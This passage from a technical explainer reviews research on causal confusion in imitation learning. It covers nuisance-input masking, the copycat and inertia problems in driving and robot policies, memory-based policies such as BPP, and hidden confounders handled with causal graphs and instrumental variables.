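Since the log isn't enough to identify the causes, de Haan and colleagues train a policy for every possible set of causes and then test the policies. Each of n inputs may or may not be a cause, which gives 2ⁿ sets. MountainCar with the extra input has three inputs and so eight sets, but a game screen summarised in 30 numbers has about a billion.

One network can learn all of them together. For each training example, a program draws a random mask G, a list of n ones and zeros, and multiplies each input by its entry in the mask. The network receives the masked input along with the mask itself:

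π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G),

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Including the mask lets the network distinguish an input it isn't allowed to see from one whose value really is zero. Training otherwise proceeds as in ordinary cloning. Afterwards, fixing G picks out one policy, for example the one that sees the pedestrian but not the brake light.

There are two ways to choose the mask. One is to ask the demonstrator what to do in particular situations. The program runs a mixture of the policies, collects the situations that arise, and selects those in which the policies disagree most. For example, if a pedestrian is ahead and the light is off, a policy that uses only the light drives on, while a policy that responds only to the pedestrian will brake. The demonstrator's answer in that situation is strong evidence for one policy over the other. The program then favours masks whose policies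 predict the demonstrator's answers well.

The other way is to let the policies act and compare their *returns*, the total reward for each episode. After every episode, a linear regression estimates how much each visible input adds to the return, and the program picks the next mask at random, with a higher chance of keeping inputs that help. This requires one weight per input instead of a score for each of the 2ⁿ masks. It assumes that the inputs contribute independently, which could fail if two inputs are useful only together.

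In MountainCar and Hopper, choosing masks by returns took tens of episodes to produce policies nearly as good as those that had never seen the previous action. The chosen masks kept the true causes and dropped the nuisance variable. GAIL, the adversarial method described earlier, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. The previous action did not noticeably hurt GAIL, perhaps because it trains in the environment, where copying its last action has visible consequences.

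Questioning the demonstrator closed only part of the gap but took few queries. DAgger, an older method in which the demonstrator labels situations the policy gets into, needed hundreds of queries for similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. In the Atari games, questioning did not help at all. De Haan and colleagues suspect that agreement with the demonstrator is an imperfect stand-in for reward, since a policy can agree in nearly every frame and still miss the ball.

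### Inputs that mix several things

A mask can remove the brake light only if some input represents the brake light alone. An image has no such input, since the same pixel may show a paddle in one frame and the background in the next. For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues therefore first trained a β-VAE, a network trained to compress each image into a short list of numbers, each with a separate meaning. They used 30 numbers for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown.

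The compression itself lowered scores somewhat. Compared with policies that used the same compression but never saw the digit, choosing by returns recovered the full reward in Pong and UpNDown and part of it in Enduro. To check what the method had rejected in Pong, the researchers randomised the rejected numbers and turned the result back into images. The ball and paddles stayed where they were, but the digit changed or became unreadable.

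A more direct test of the need for separate inputs used MountainCar. A fixed random rotation turned its three inputs into new numbers that each mixed position, velocity and previous action. This kept all the information, but no mask could isolate the previous action. With the rotated inputs, the reward was −145 instead of −137 after 30 episodes of choosing masks by returns, and −165 instead of −140 after 20 questions to the demonstrator.

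Both ways of choosing a mask also use information that the log lacks, either the demonstrator's answer in a new situation or a score for a new run. De Haan and colleagues suggest using returns when only recordings are available, but someone still has to run and score the candidate policies, which for a car would include the one that never brakes.

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that requires no questions to the demonstrator and no rewards, only the freedom to set the state in which a run begins. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the method never masks an input that influences the demonstrator, although it may leave some nuisance variables in. The method also assumes separate inputs, and the paper demonstrates it on two simple simulated systems, the pole-balancing task CartPole and the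 two-jointed arm Reacher. Setting the starting state is still a causal intervention, but it adds little work because someone has to put the cup somewhere before each recording anyway.

### Hiding whole objects during training

An engineer who has only the recorded demonstrations can still make it harder for a policy to depend on any single cue. *Object-Aware Regularization* introduces OREO, a method that hides randomly chosen objects from the network during training. A policy that relies on the brake light would then often have to predict the driver's action without it.

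OREO first trains a second kind of image compressor, a VQ-VAE, on the demonstration images. The VQ-VAE divides each image into a grid and assigns each cell one of 512 codes. Cells that show similar things tend to get the same code or similar ones, so the paddles in Pong share a code and the background has others. While the policy trains, OREO switches off each code with probability one half and blanks every cell that has it. Ordinary *dropout* blanks cells or units individually, which is less effective because the neighbours of a hidden cell usually show the rest of the digit.

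The researchers tested OREO on 27 Atari games with the previous action shown on the screen. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%, plain cloning averaged 73.2% and OREO 105.6%. DropBlock, which blanks random square patches, averaged 91.7%. A few games with very high scores raise OREO's average, and its median was only 51.2%, compared with 44.1% for plain cloning. OREO was the best of the eight methods in 15 games but did worse than plain cloning in Asterix and Breakout.

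In the same experiments, the earlier method of de Haan and colleagues averaged 71.7% without its selection step, slightly below plain cloning, and letting it interact with the games improved it only a little. One likely reason is that a complicated screen is hard to separate into independent factors. In a driving simulator, with 150 demonstrations, OREO raised success from 43% to 70% on routes with one turn and from 16.9% to 35.7% on full navigation.

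OREO relies on the assumption that a policy should use everything in the picture, and it doesn't determine which objects are causes. The assumption helps when the true cause is a visible object that the network would otherwise ignore. Nothing is hidden at test time, so the policy can still use the digit. Something that covers much of the scene, such as dim light, would probably be harder to hide because it affects many codes at once.

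### A white background and the wrong pull

Unlike the brake light and the digit in Pong, a background is not an effect of the demonstrator's actions, but it can mislead a policy in the same way if it happens to accompany one kind of movement. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) set up such a case with a real robot arm that had to take a particular book from a shelf. The arm had to pull the book horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book was stacked on it. The recordings contained equal numbers of both movements, but most horizontal pulls took place against a white background and most vertical ones against another colour.

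The researchers trained a diffusion policy on these recordings and tested it only with the white background, varying the number and position of the other books. It succeeded in 44% of 25 rollouts. It often pulled horizontally when there was a book on top, which then fell. The stacked book was in plain view, but the policy relied on the background instead. Feedback contributed little to this failure, since the arm could not change the colour of the background.

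To find the demonstrations responsible, Agia and colleagues used *influence functions*, which estimate how a trained network would change if one training example counted for slightly more. They recorded 25 rollouts of the faulty policy and marked each as a success (+1) or a failure (−1). For every demonstration, they estimated how much it had raised the probability of the actions in each rollout, multiplied this by the rollout's mark, and averaged the results. Demonstrations that mainly made the actions in failed rollouts more likely got low scores. Horizontal pulls against white scored low, and they removed the lowest-scoring half of the demonstrations. The policy they trained on the rest succeeded in 84% of rollouts.

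With 25 rollouts for each policy, successes rose from 11 to 21. This improvement is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain. Removing data does not by itself explain the gain, because DemInf, which ranks demonstrations by how varied and predictable they are, ranked the more uniform horizontal pulls higher and barely improved the policy. Another method, Demo-SCORE, trains a classifier to tell successful rollouts from failed ones. Because the failures had a stacked book in view, the classifier associated the book with failure, though the book was itself a misleading cue.

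*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents the method as a way to explain failures that a robot's monitoring system can only detect. Like choosing a mask by returns, the method requires someone to run the policy and mark the results, so the log alone would not have been enough. It also needed exceptions in the log, in this case a few demonstrations that showed a vertical pull against a white background and made up a larger share of the data after the removal. If every demonstration with a white background had shown a horizontal pull, someone would have had to record new ones, as with the cup that never moved.

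## Why can seeing past frames make a cloned policy worse?

Past frames can show a policy things that a single camera image doesn't, such as how fast the car ahead is moving or what the robot's arm is hiding from view. Yet cloned policies sometimes perform worse with past frames than without them, as in the driving comparison in the previous section. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) named a common cause the "copycat problem", in which the policy works out the demonstrator's previous action from the past frames and predicts that the next action will be the same.

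The brake light in the earlier example displayed the driver's previous action. Two consecutive frames can reveal that action without a light, because an unchanged view means the car is standing still. In the invented recording, a policy that always repeats the previous action is therefore as accurate as the one that followed the light. It misses only the 20 frames in 1,000 where the driver reacted to something. Once the policy controls the car, it can only repeat its own actions. If the car starts at rest, the policy keeps braking and the car never moves.

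### Why validation doesn't catch it

The copycat shortcut works as well on held-out recordings as on the training data, because in both the driver mostly does the same thing from one frame to the next. Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* that training and validation loss are both low, so this is not ordinary overfitting. Engineers often guard against overfitting by stopping training when validation loss starts to rise, but with this shortcut it may never rise.

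Cloning can even select a copying policy over one that drives well. Suppose another policy reacts to the road two frames sooner than the driver. Its actions differ from the driver's in the two frames before each of the 20 changes, or 40 frames in all, so it is only 96% accurate. It might drive better than the driver did, but the copying policy has the lower error.

*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a general condition. If ε is the fraction of frames in which earlier actions fail to predict the demonstrator's next one, and each such frame counts as an error of 1, then a policy that copies earlier actions has a training error of ε. Cloning favors this policy over the one that would earn the most reward if the latter's training error is above ε. In the example, the better policy's error is 0.04 and ε is 0.02. The condition is easier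 to meet when the demonstrator changes action less often, which lowers ε, and when the images are harder to interpret, which raises the better policy's error. Wen, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the argument isn't rigorous, because some third policy might drive well and still have a lower error than the copying one.

### Cars that stop and never restart

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) had already reported a version of this failure, the "inertia problem", in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. The policy received one image, a route command such as "turn left" and the car's measured speed, but no past frames. However, a speed of zero shows that the driver was holding the car still, much as a past frame would. In the recordings, a car that had stopped at a red light almost always stayed still in the next frame,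 so the policy learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. The researchers attributed a failure to inertia if the car ran out of time after at least eight seconds without using the throttle.

The researchers trained policies on 2 to 100 hours of driving by a program, and the share of inertia failures rose with the number of hours. On empty streets in a new town with new weather, the policy trained on 10 hours completed 90.7% of its routes, while the one trained on 100 hours completed 55.3%. Runs that timed out rose from 4% to 42%, though some may have had causes other than inertia. In the training town and weather, the two policies did about equally well (97.3% and 96.3%). Codevilla and colleagues explain that the extra hours contained mostly routine driving, so variety grew more slowly than the amount of data.

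As a remedy, they also trained the image-processing part of the network to predict the car's speed. They meant this to make the network rely more on visual signs of how fast the car should go, such as a clear road or a traffic light, and less on the speedometer. Some cars still failed to restart. In the new town and weather, success rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic.

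### Finding the previous action in the input

A policy can learn to copy its previous action even when its input doesn't include that action or the robot's speed. Wen and colleagues showed this in 2020 with six simulated robots, including the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. Their policies received the joint positions at two consecutive time steps, without velocities. For each robot, the researchers trained a small network to predict an action from the previous nine, once on the demonstrator's runs and once on the cloned policy's. The policy's actions were more predictable than the demonstrator's in all six tasks, and in Hopper the prediction error was one-eighth as large. The more predictable a policy's actions were relative to the demonstrator's, the less reward it tended to earn. Some cloned policies never got HalfCheetah, a running robot, to start moving, and one Walker2d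 fell over because its right knee stayed straight.

The researchers also trained a network to guess the previous action from the current one, with and without the Hopper policy's internal features. Adding the features made the error 13 times smaller, so the policy had recovered the previous action from the joint positions.

Chuang and colleagues used a causal intervention in CARLA to test whether a policy acts on such information. They took moments when the car was moving and the policy chose to keep driving, then replaced every past frame with a copy of the current one, as if the car had been standing still. After this change, an ordinary policy with history chose to stop in 40.9% of cases, although they report that nothing in those scenes called for a stop.

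In five of the six robot tasks in the 2020 experiments, policies that saw two time steps still earned more reward than policies that saw one. A policy can therefore benefit from past observations even when copying reduces that benefit.

### Early remedies

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers tried three ways of removing the shortcut. The 2020 method makes the previous action harder to recover. An encoder network compresses the observations into features, and a second network predicts the next action from them. A third network, the adversary, predicts the previous action from the same features, and the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. Because consecutive actions are usually similar, erasing everything about the previous action would also erase most of the information needed to predict the next one. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action. Removing information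 the two actions share then doesn't make the adversary's predictions worse, so the encoder learns to remove only what is specific to the previous action. A further penalty limits how much information the features carry.

The full method raised the average reward from 293 to 1,086 in Hopper, where the demonstrators averaged 1,780, and from 592 to 1,296 in Walker2d, where they averaged 2,428. Using the adversary without the penalty made the error on held-out Hopper demonstrations about ten times larger, but the reward still more than doubled. The researchers reported that they had not yet seen a significant improvement on tasks with images.

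Their 2021 method changes how much each frame counts in training. A small network first learns to predict each action from earlier actions alone. Where it fails, the demonstrator was probably reacting to something new, such as a light turning green, so the frame gets extra weight. In the invented recording, counting the 20 change frames ten times each raises the copying policy's total error from 20 to 200. The total for the policy that reacts two frames early stays at 40, so cloning now selects that policy.

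Wen and colleagues tested this in dense CARLA traffic, with and without the car's speed as an input. The table gives the percentage of test episodes completed.

| Policy | Speed given | Speed withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Current frame only | 42.7 | 9.2 |
| Past frames, ordinary cloning | 33.0 | 25.7 |
| Past frames, extra weight on changes | 43.4 | 36.8 |

When the policy with history was also given the speed, the method only made it perform as well as the policy without history. The researchers suspect that speed was most of what the past frames could have added. When they withheld speed, the policy needed history, and the extra weight helped it use that history better. Very high weights hurt performance, and some cars failed to stay in their lane. A wrongly recorded action could also be mistaken for a reaction and given extra weight.

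Chuang and colleagues instead split the network in two. One part takes in the past frames and learns to predict only the change in action, aₜ − aₜ₋₁, called the *residual*. Its features are then less likely to contain the previous action and more likely to contain whatever made the driver react. The other part chooses the action from the current frame and these features. The researchers kept the second part's training from altering the first, because that might bring the shortcut back.

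In dense traffic with speed withheld, this raised the number of successful runs from 34.1 to 52.0 out of 100, compared with 41.9 for giving extra weight to changes. In the test with frozen past frames, needless stops fell from 40.9% to 16.2%. Much of the gain seems to come from splitting the network rather than from the residual itself. The policy still succeeded in 47.0 runs out of 100 when the researchers made the part that sees the past predict the previous action, which ought to encourage copying.

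### Tasks that need a memory

The simplest way to prevent copying from past frames is to leave them out. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang et al., 2025) lists RT-2, OpenVLA and π0 among the models that exclude history, and says many designers left it out because of reports that it worsened performance.

Removing past frames doesn't work when the current image lacks information the robot needs. In one task from *BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a two-armed robot had to put two handfuls of marshmallows in a bowl and then press a button. A policy that saw only the current frame sometimes pressed the button after one handful. In another task, the robot had to search six drawers for a key, and a policy without memory could open and close the same drawer repeatedly.

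Torne and colleagues measured copying in diffusion policies and found the opposite of the earlier problem. As in the 2020 test, they trained a small network to predict each action from the one before. Policies trained by ordinary regression produced actions that were more predictable than the demonstrator's, while the actions of diffusion policies were roughly 10 to 100 times less predictable than the demonstrator's. They concluded that diffusion policies make too little use of the past. The low predictability might also come from jerky movement caused by random sampling, so it is only indirect evidence of how much these policies use the past.

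Their remedy, *past-token prediction*, trains the policy to output its past actions along with the future ones. This makes the policy keep the information that the 2020 method tried to erase. To save computing time, the researchers first train the image encoder on short histories, then freeze it and train the rest of the policy on stored image features. During a rollout, the robot can also generate several candidate sequences and choose the one whose predicted past actions best match those it took. Raising the number of candidates from one to five added about 5% to the success rate on three difficult simulated tasks.

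On four real tasks that required memory, such as counting scoops or replacing one mug with another, the method succeeded in 70% of trials on average, compared with 15% for policies without history. Policies that received history without past-token prediction almost never succeeded on three of the four tasks, and often failed at basic movements such as grasping.

### Keeping a few important moments

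Mark and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is that the recorded histories vary too little. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, but demonstrators record only a few of them, mostly without mistakes. A robot that misses the marshmallows twice has a history unlike any in the demonstrations, even though the bowl is in a familiar state.

In one simulated task, a robot had to press seven buttons in a fixed order. The buttons changed places in every episode, so the policy had to know how many it had already pressed. Researchers trained the policy to predict this number as well as the actions. Its predictions improved on held-out demonstrations, but in the policy's own rollouts their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and task success fell from 56% to 19%. The policy had apparently learned to infer the count from cues that worked only in the demonstrators'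 histories.

Big Picture Policies (BPP) replace the full history with a few important past frames. For each task, someone writes down which events matter, such as a handful of marshmallows landing in the bowl. About once a second, the vision-language model Gemini 3 Pro checks whether such an event has happened. When it detects one, the system adds that frame to the policy's input. Two missed grasps therefore add nothing to the input. The check takes three to five seconds, so training leaves out important frames from the last three seconds to match what the robot will have available.

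The percentages below are success rates on real robots.

| Task | BPP | Past-token prediction | Full history | Current frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshmallows | 65 | 35 | 25 | 40 |
| Mug replacement | 60 | 40 | 5 | 0 |
| Stacking puzzle | 56 | 52 | 21 | 6.5 |
| Drawer search | 33.3 | 0 | 0 | 11.1 |
| Average of the four | 53.6 | 31.8 | 12.8 | 14.4 |

When given the full history, the marshmallow policy sometimes made the dropping movement with an empty gripper or tried to grasp again after a successful grasp. Past-token prediction helped most in the mug and puzzle tasks, where past actions show how far the robot has got. In the drawer search, the arm pulls back both when a drawer is empty and when it has failed to grasp the key, so its past actions alone don't show which happened.

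BPP still failed in almost half of the trials. Most failures came from situations the demonstrations didn't cover, such as a key dropped inside a drawer, and a few came from the vision-language model misclassifying an empty drop as a successful one. The method also needs a person to specify which events matter, though one might hope the policy would learn some of this from the recordings.

### More data and longer predictions

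With enough demonstrations of the mug task, the policy with the full history caught up with BPP. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, also found that long histories cause less trouble than earlier papers suggested. They trained nearly 200 policies with different amounts of data, lengths of history and network designs. In one simulated task, the robot pushed a block to the centre of the table, moved away, and then had to push the block back to its starting place. Policies with long histories did poorly with half the usual amount of data but well with the full amount. When they failed, it was usually at pushing the block. Policies that got it to any of the possible starting places usually chose the right one.

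Agarwal and colleagues suspect that policies given a long history overfit when data is scarce, and then make errors that lead the robot into unfamiliar situations. If so, some failures of diffusion policies with history may be ordinary overfitting. They add that nobody has yet rigorously established how far causal confusion explains these failures.

The network design also mattered. A diffusion transformer like the one Torne and colleagues used failed in many of the tests, which might explain why policies with history but without past-token prediction did so badly in their experiments. Agarwal and colleagues' own design achieved a high success rate with 100 demonstrations and a history of 92 frames on a marshmallow task adapted from the BPP experiments, although the robot and its surroundings differed from those in the original. Agarwal and colleagues found that freezing the image encoder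 contributed to the success of past-token prediction, while Mark and colleagues found that it made policies with history considerably worse.

Longer action chunks also help. In the button task, Mark and colleagues trained a classifier to read the number of presses from the policy's features. Its error was 7.2 times as high on rollouts as on demonstrations for a policy that predicted 10 actions at once, but only 2.9 times as high for one that predicted 50. The reason may be that copying the last action fails more often over a longer chunk. In the braking example, it is wrong for the next frame only 2% of the time, but if the ten stops are evenly spaced, about 70% of 50-frame chunks contain a change that copying would miss. A policy that predicted 50 actions but carried out only 10 still did much better than one trained to predict 10, so the benefit came largely from training.

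### Do large models still copy?

None of these experiments tested a large VLA that takes past frames as input. Such a model might copy less than the early driving policies if it predicts long chunks and its training data contains more varied histories. Torne and colleagues cite reports that general-purpose policies also get worse with history, but something other than copying could cause the drop. The model TraceVLA avoids a long series of images by drawing the robot's past path on the current one, but Mark and colleagues object that the path doesn't show what happened to the objects.

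A VLA without past frames can still have a related problem. The cars that failed to restart received only one image and a speed reading, and a robot's joint readings could similarly reveal that it is at rest. Cowling's arms, which often never moved after training on recordings with idle starts, may be an example. For a VLA that does use past frames, engineers could repeat the test by Chuang and colleagues by replacing those frames with copies of the current one while the arm is reaching for a cup and checking whether it stops.

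## What if the demonstrator knew something the sensors did not record?

Leaving out past frames or hiding the brake light can help when a policy relies on the wrong part of a recording, but not when the cause of the demonstrator's action is missing from the recording. For example, an operator may act after feeling a force through the controller, glimpsing something around a corner, or hearing a colleague ask for the blue cup, none of which the sensors recorded.

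Suppose a teleoperator opens jars using a controller that lets her feel the force at the gripper. Half of the lids are stuck. She twists hard when a lid feels stuck and gently otherwise, because a gentle twist doesn't move a stuck lid and a hard twist sends a loose one flying. She opens every jar cleanly. Just before the twist, the camera shows the same image in both cases, so the log pairs that image with a hard twist half the time and a gentle twist the other half.

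The cloned policy that best fits this log twists hard at random in half of its rollouts. Its force is right for half the jars, so it opens only those cleanly. A policy trained by least squares may do even worse, because it predicts the average of the two forces, which could be too weak for a stuck lid and too strong for a loose one. More recordings would only give a more precise estimate of the fifty-fifty split. The training penalty doesn't reveal the problem either, because it stays at 0.69 per twist, as it would if the operator had varied her force for no reason.

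Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, trace the problem to learning from someone else's experience. In their sports example, an injury affects both whether a player shoots and whether the shot goes in. The player knows about the injury, but a coach who doesn't can misjudge how much a shot is worth. A robot that learns from its own attempts avoids this, because it has access to everything its choices depended on. The problem also doesn't arise if the demonstrator and the policy act on the same signals. An operator who worked only from the robot's camera images would come close, although she would still remember her instructions.

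### Treating one's own action as evidence

A policy that receives its own past actions as input can make a second error. In the log, a hard twist is good evidence that the lid was stuck, because the operator twisted hard after feeling it stick. When the policy twists hard by chance, the twist is not evidence about the lid. But the policy has learned from the log to treat it as evidence, so it goes on to do whatever the operator did next with stuck lids. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this "self-delusion".

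Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. The demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on the recordings can't see where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If the model conditions on this action, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in 1 | open 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

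This would be correct if the demonstrator had opened the box. Because the model chose at random, the calculation should treat the action as an intervention, which removes the arrow from the prize's location to the choice:

P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) = ½.

The model that conditions on its action therefore predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it opens, and finds one half the time.

A model that treats its own action as evidence of what the demonstrator knew can assign a higher probability to that action being the best one even after it fails. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a machine with five levers, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator knows the best lever and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model starts by pulling lever 3 and gets nothing. If it conditions on the pull, lever 3 has a weight of 0.6 × 0.25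 = 0.15 and each other lever 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075, so the probability that lever 3 is the best rises from 20% to 33%. Treating the pull as an intervention drops the factors 0.6 and 0.1, and the probability falls to about 8%.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each calculation. With conditioning, the agent settled on a wrong lever in two of the three runs, and in one of those it pulled lever 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds for only five payouts. With intervention, the agent was mostly pulling the best lever by the end of all three runs.

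When the demonstrator relied on information the sensors did not record, the robot's behavior looks like the copycat shortcut. A copying policy neglects better cues in its input, but here the network may fit the recordings perfectly and still fail because its input lacks that information. Neither more data nor a larger network removes the error.

Ortega and colleagues address this problem by letting the model act during training, asking a demonstrator who knows the hidden fact what to do next, and training the model on the answer. The model then learns that its own earlier choices carry no information about that fact. DAgger collects answers in a similar way, but does so to cover unfamiliar situations.

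A log records only what followed the operator's own actions. If the operator twisted a lid gently and the policy chooses a hard twist, the next recorded frame doesn't show what would follow. Switching to a recording that began with a hard twist doesn't help, because it shows a different lid. Ortega and colleagues conclude that training from demonstrations alone requires assumptions about what the hidden fact might be.

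The effect is small when the observations soon reveal the hidden fact, as when the lid visibly turns after the first twist. Policies that don't take past frames or actions as input have fewer chances to make this error, but they may still make it when the current image shows a tight grip that the policy itself chose at random.

### When a missing cause does no harm

Some hidden causes don't matter. Suppose the operator grips the jar from the left or the right depending on which of her hands is tired, and both grips work equally well. The log doesn't record the tired hand, but a policy that uses each grip as often as she did will open as many jars. The two situations have different causal graphs:

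- **Stuck lid:** stuck lid → force of twist → jar opened, and also stuck lid → jar opened.
- **Tired hand:** tired hand → side of grip → jar opened.

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give a general condition for telling such cases apart. Once every arrow leaving the action is deleted from the causal graph, there must be a set of recorded variables, none of them an effect of the action, that blocks all remaining connections between the action and the outcome. If such a set exists, a policy that copies the demonstrator's action frequencies given those variables will match the demonstrator's results. Otherwise, the graph alone can't guarantee a match.

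In the tired-hand graph, deleting the arrow from the grip to the jar disconnects them, so the condition holds without any recorded variables. In the stuck-lid graph, the same deletion leaves a connection through the lid, and no recorded variable can block it. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the failure with a driver who reacts to the tail light of the car ahead, while the drone recording the traffic from above can't see that light. In their small numerical version, the driver earns a reward of 1 and the clone earns 0.5, the same shortfall as with the jars.

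Adding a recorded variable can break the condition. In another highway test, the log included the braking of a car in the left lane, which depended on both the hidden tail light and the hidden weather. The weather also affected the driver's reward. The light and the weather were independent overall, but among moments when the left car braked, good weather made it more likely that the light was on. Using the left car's braking as an input therefore created a new connection between the driver's action and the reward. Without this input, the policy reproduced the distribution of the driver's rewards almost exactly, with a total difference of 0.0018, compared with 0.2937 when the input was included.

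When the condition fails, the actual probabilities in the log sometimes still help. If the action affects the outcome only through a recorded intermediate result, an engineer can look for a policy that produces that result as often as the demonstrator did. This works only if the engineer can calculate from the log how actions affect that result.

These results cover a single decision. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the condition to tasks with many decisions and gives an efficient algorithm for checking it.

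### Disturbances that last for several steps

A hidden cause can also change the recorded action even if the demonstrator does not respond to it. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, gives the example of a pilot who steers a quadcopter in a persistent wind. The log records the quadcopter's actual heading instead of the one the pilot intended. A similar problem arises when a robot assists its operator and the log stores the executed movement, which mixes the operator's intention with the robot's help.

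A gust that lasts for more than one step makes cloning go wrong in a consistent direction. Let s be the quadcopter's distance to the right of its route, in metres, and suppose the pilot corrects half of it at every step. The recorded movement also includes the current gust g and the previous one:

aₜ = −0.5sₜ + gₜ + gₜ₋₁, and sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + aₜ.

A gust that pushes the quadcopter to the right of its route is still pushing it right on the next step, so the pilot's correction to the left looks weaker than it was. If the gusts are independent with variance 1, the position has variance 4 and a covariance of 1 with the gust that is still blowing. Least squares then estimates the correction as −0.5 + ¼ = −0.25, so the cloned policy corrects half as strongly as the pilot, however long the log is.

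Economists use *instrumental variables* for problems of this kind. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* explains them with airline tickets. Holidays raise both prices and sales, so the data can make it seem that higher prices increase sales. Fuel costs affect sales only through the ticket price, so economists can use the price changes caused by fuel costs to estimate how price affects sales.

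The quadcopter's position one step earlier can serve as the instrument. It affects the current position but can't depend on either gust in the current movement. Its covariance is −1.5 with the current movement and 3 with the current position. Dividing the first by the second gives −0.5, the pilot's true correction.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) applies modern versions of this technique to imitation. It presents two algorithms, DoubIL, which can use a simulator, and ResiduIL, which uses only recordings. Both compared favourably with behavioural cloning on simulated control tasks, and neither requires further input from the demonstrator.

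The correction assumes that the disturbance adds to the action and fades after a known time. If each gust lasted ten steps, only positions from further back could serve as instruments, and they would predict the current position less well. If the wind blew steadily throughout the flight, no earlier position would be a valid instrument.

This technique also doesn't solve the jar problem, because the operator responded to the stuck lid and the policy must too. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates hidden causes that the demonstrator could see from those that only disturbed the actions, and treats the model of Swamy and colleagues as the special case with only disturbances. When both kinds of cause are present, a policy can use its history to infer what the demonstrator knew. For example, a lid that hasn't turned after the first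 twist is probably stuck.

### A compass in the wind

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) tested whether choosing inputs from a causal graph helps in longer simulated tasks. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot with eight joints walks through a maze while an unrecorded wind pushes it. The demonstrator, a trained program, can sense which way its body is facing, but the learner instead receives a compass reading that the wind deflects. In HumanoidMaze, a humanoid with 21 joints walks over ground shaken by tremors. The learner receives a vibration sensor's reading instead of the velocity of its centre of mass.

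Like the left car's braking, the compass reading depends on two hidden variables, the robot's heading and the wind, and affects nothing else. Tagor and colleagues analyze a simplified case with two routes. The exposed route succeeds only in calm weather, and the sheltered one succeeds 75% of the time in any weather. During the demonstrations the wind blows a quarter of the time, so the routes succeed equally often and the demonstrator takes whichever it is facing. The wind reverses the compass reading, but the reading is right often enough for a cloned policy to follow it.

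If the wind then blows three-quarters of the time, the success rate of the policy that follows the compass falls from about 69% to 40%. A policy that ignores the compass and picks routes in the recorded proportions succeeds 58% of the time, the same as the demonstrator. Tagor and colleagues also proved that giving some observations more weight than others can't fix the policy that follows the compass, because its action is already the best prediction for each compass reading in the recordings.

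For the mazes, they trained four imitation methods with and without the misleading sensor and tested them after changing the wind or tremors. Besides cloning and GAIL, they used SQIL, which gives a reward of 1 for the demonstrator's steps and 0 for the robot's own, and IQ-Learn, which learns the long-term value of each action from the demonstrator's behaviour. The table gives success rates in per cent, first without the sensor and then with it.

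| Method | Ant, medium maze | Ant, large maze | Humanoid, medium maze | Humanoid, large maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 77.9 / 0 | 39.8 / 0 | 10.4 / 5.4 | 8 / 5 |
| GAIL | 74.1 / 0 | 7.3 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| SQIL | 90.7 / 0 | 45.0 / 0 | 24.7 / 0.1 | 8 / 0 |
| IQ-Learn | 84.3 / 0 | 58.9 / 0 | 19.1 / 2.4 | 3 / 0 |
| Demonstrator | 87.6 | 55.9 | 33.8 | 7 |

Removing the compass made the difference between failure and success in AntMaze. The method mattered too, but cloning learned only from the recordings, while the other three methods also practised in the maze. The demonstrator rarely succeeded in the large humanoid maze, so the differences there mean little.

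Under the original wind, policies with the compass earned about as much reward during training as those without it, and sometimes more. An engineer who tested only in those conditions would have had no reason to remove it. A less distorted compass can be worth keeping. When the researchers reduced the deflection to 15% of its original strength, GAIL in the medium maze succeeded in 80.5% of episodes with the compass and 76.6% without it. Cloning still did better without the compass, succeeding in 80.6% of episodes compared with 47.7% with it. The researchers chose how much the wind distorts the compass, so the experiment can't show how often real sensors mislead a policy this badly.

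### What a robot log seldom supports

Tagor and colleagues gave their programs the causal graph. For a real robot, someone has to draw it, including arrows from causes that nobody recorded. If an arrow from a hidden cause to the action is missing, the method may select the wrong inputs. It is hard to check for missing arrows from the log, which may combine the work of dozens of operators who each responded to different things. Like the masks of de Haan and colleagues, the method also needs separate variables, which a camera image doesn't provide.

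Tagor and colleagues assume that hidden influences reach back only a few steps and that the graph has the same structure at every step. This keeps the calculation manageable in episodes of up to 2,000 steps. Examining all 2,000 took more than four hours, while a short window took a few seconds. The assumption suits a gust of wind, but not a spoken request, which matters until the robot has finished, or the force on a lid, which starts to matter only when the gripper touches it. Even in AntMaze, the strict condition for matching the demonstrator fails because the robot's heading is missing, but the method still works because the joint angles, positions and velocities contain enough information for the robot to find its way.

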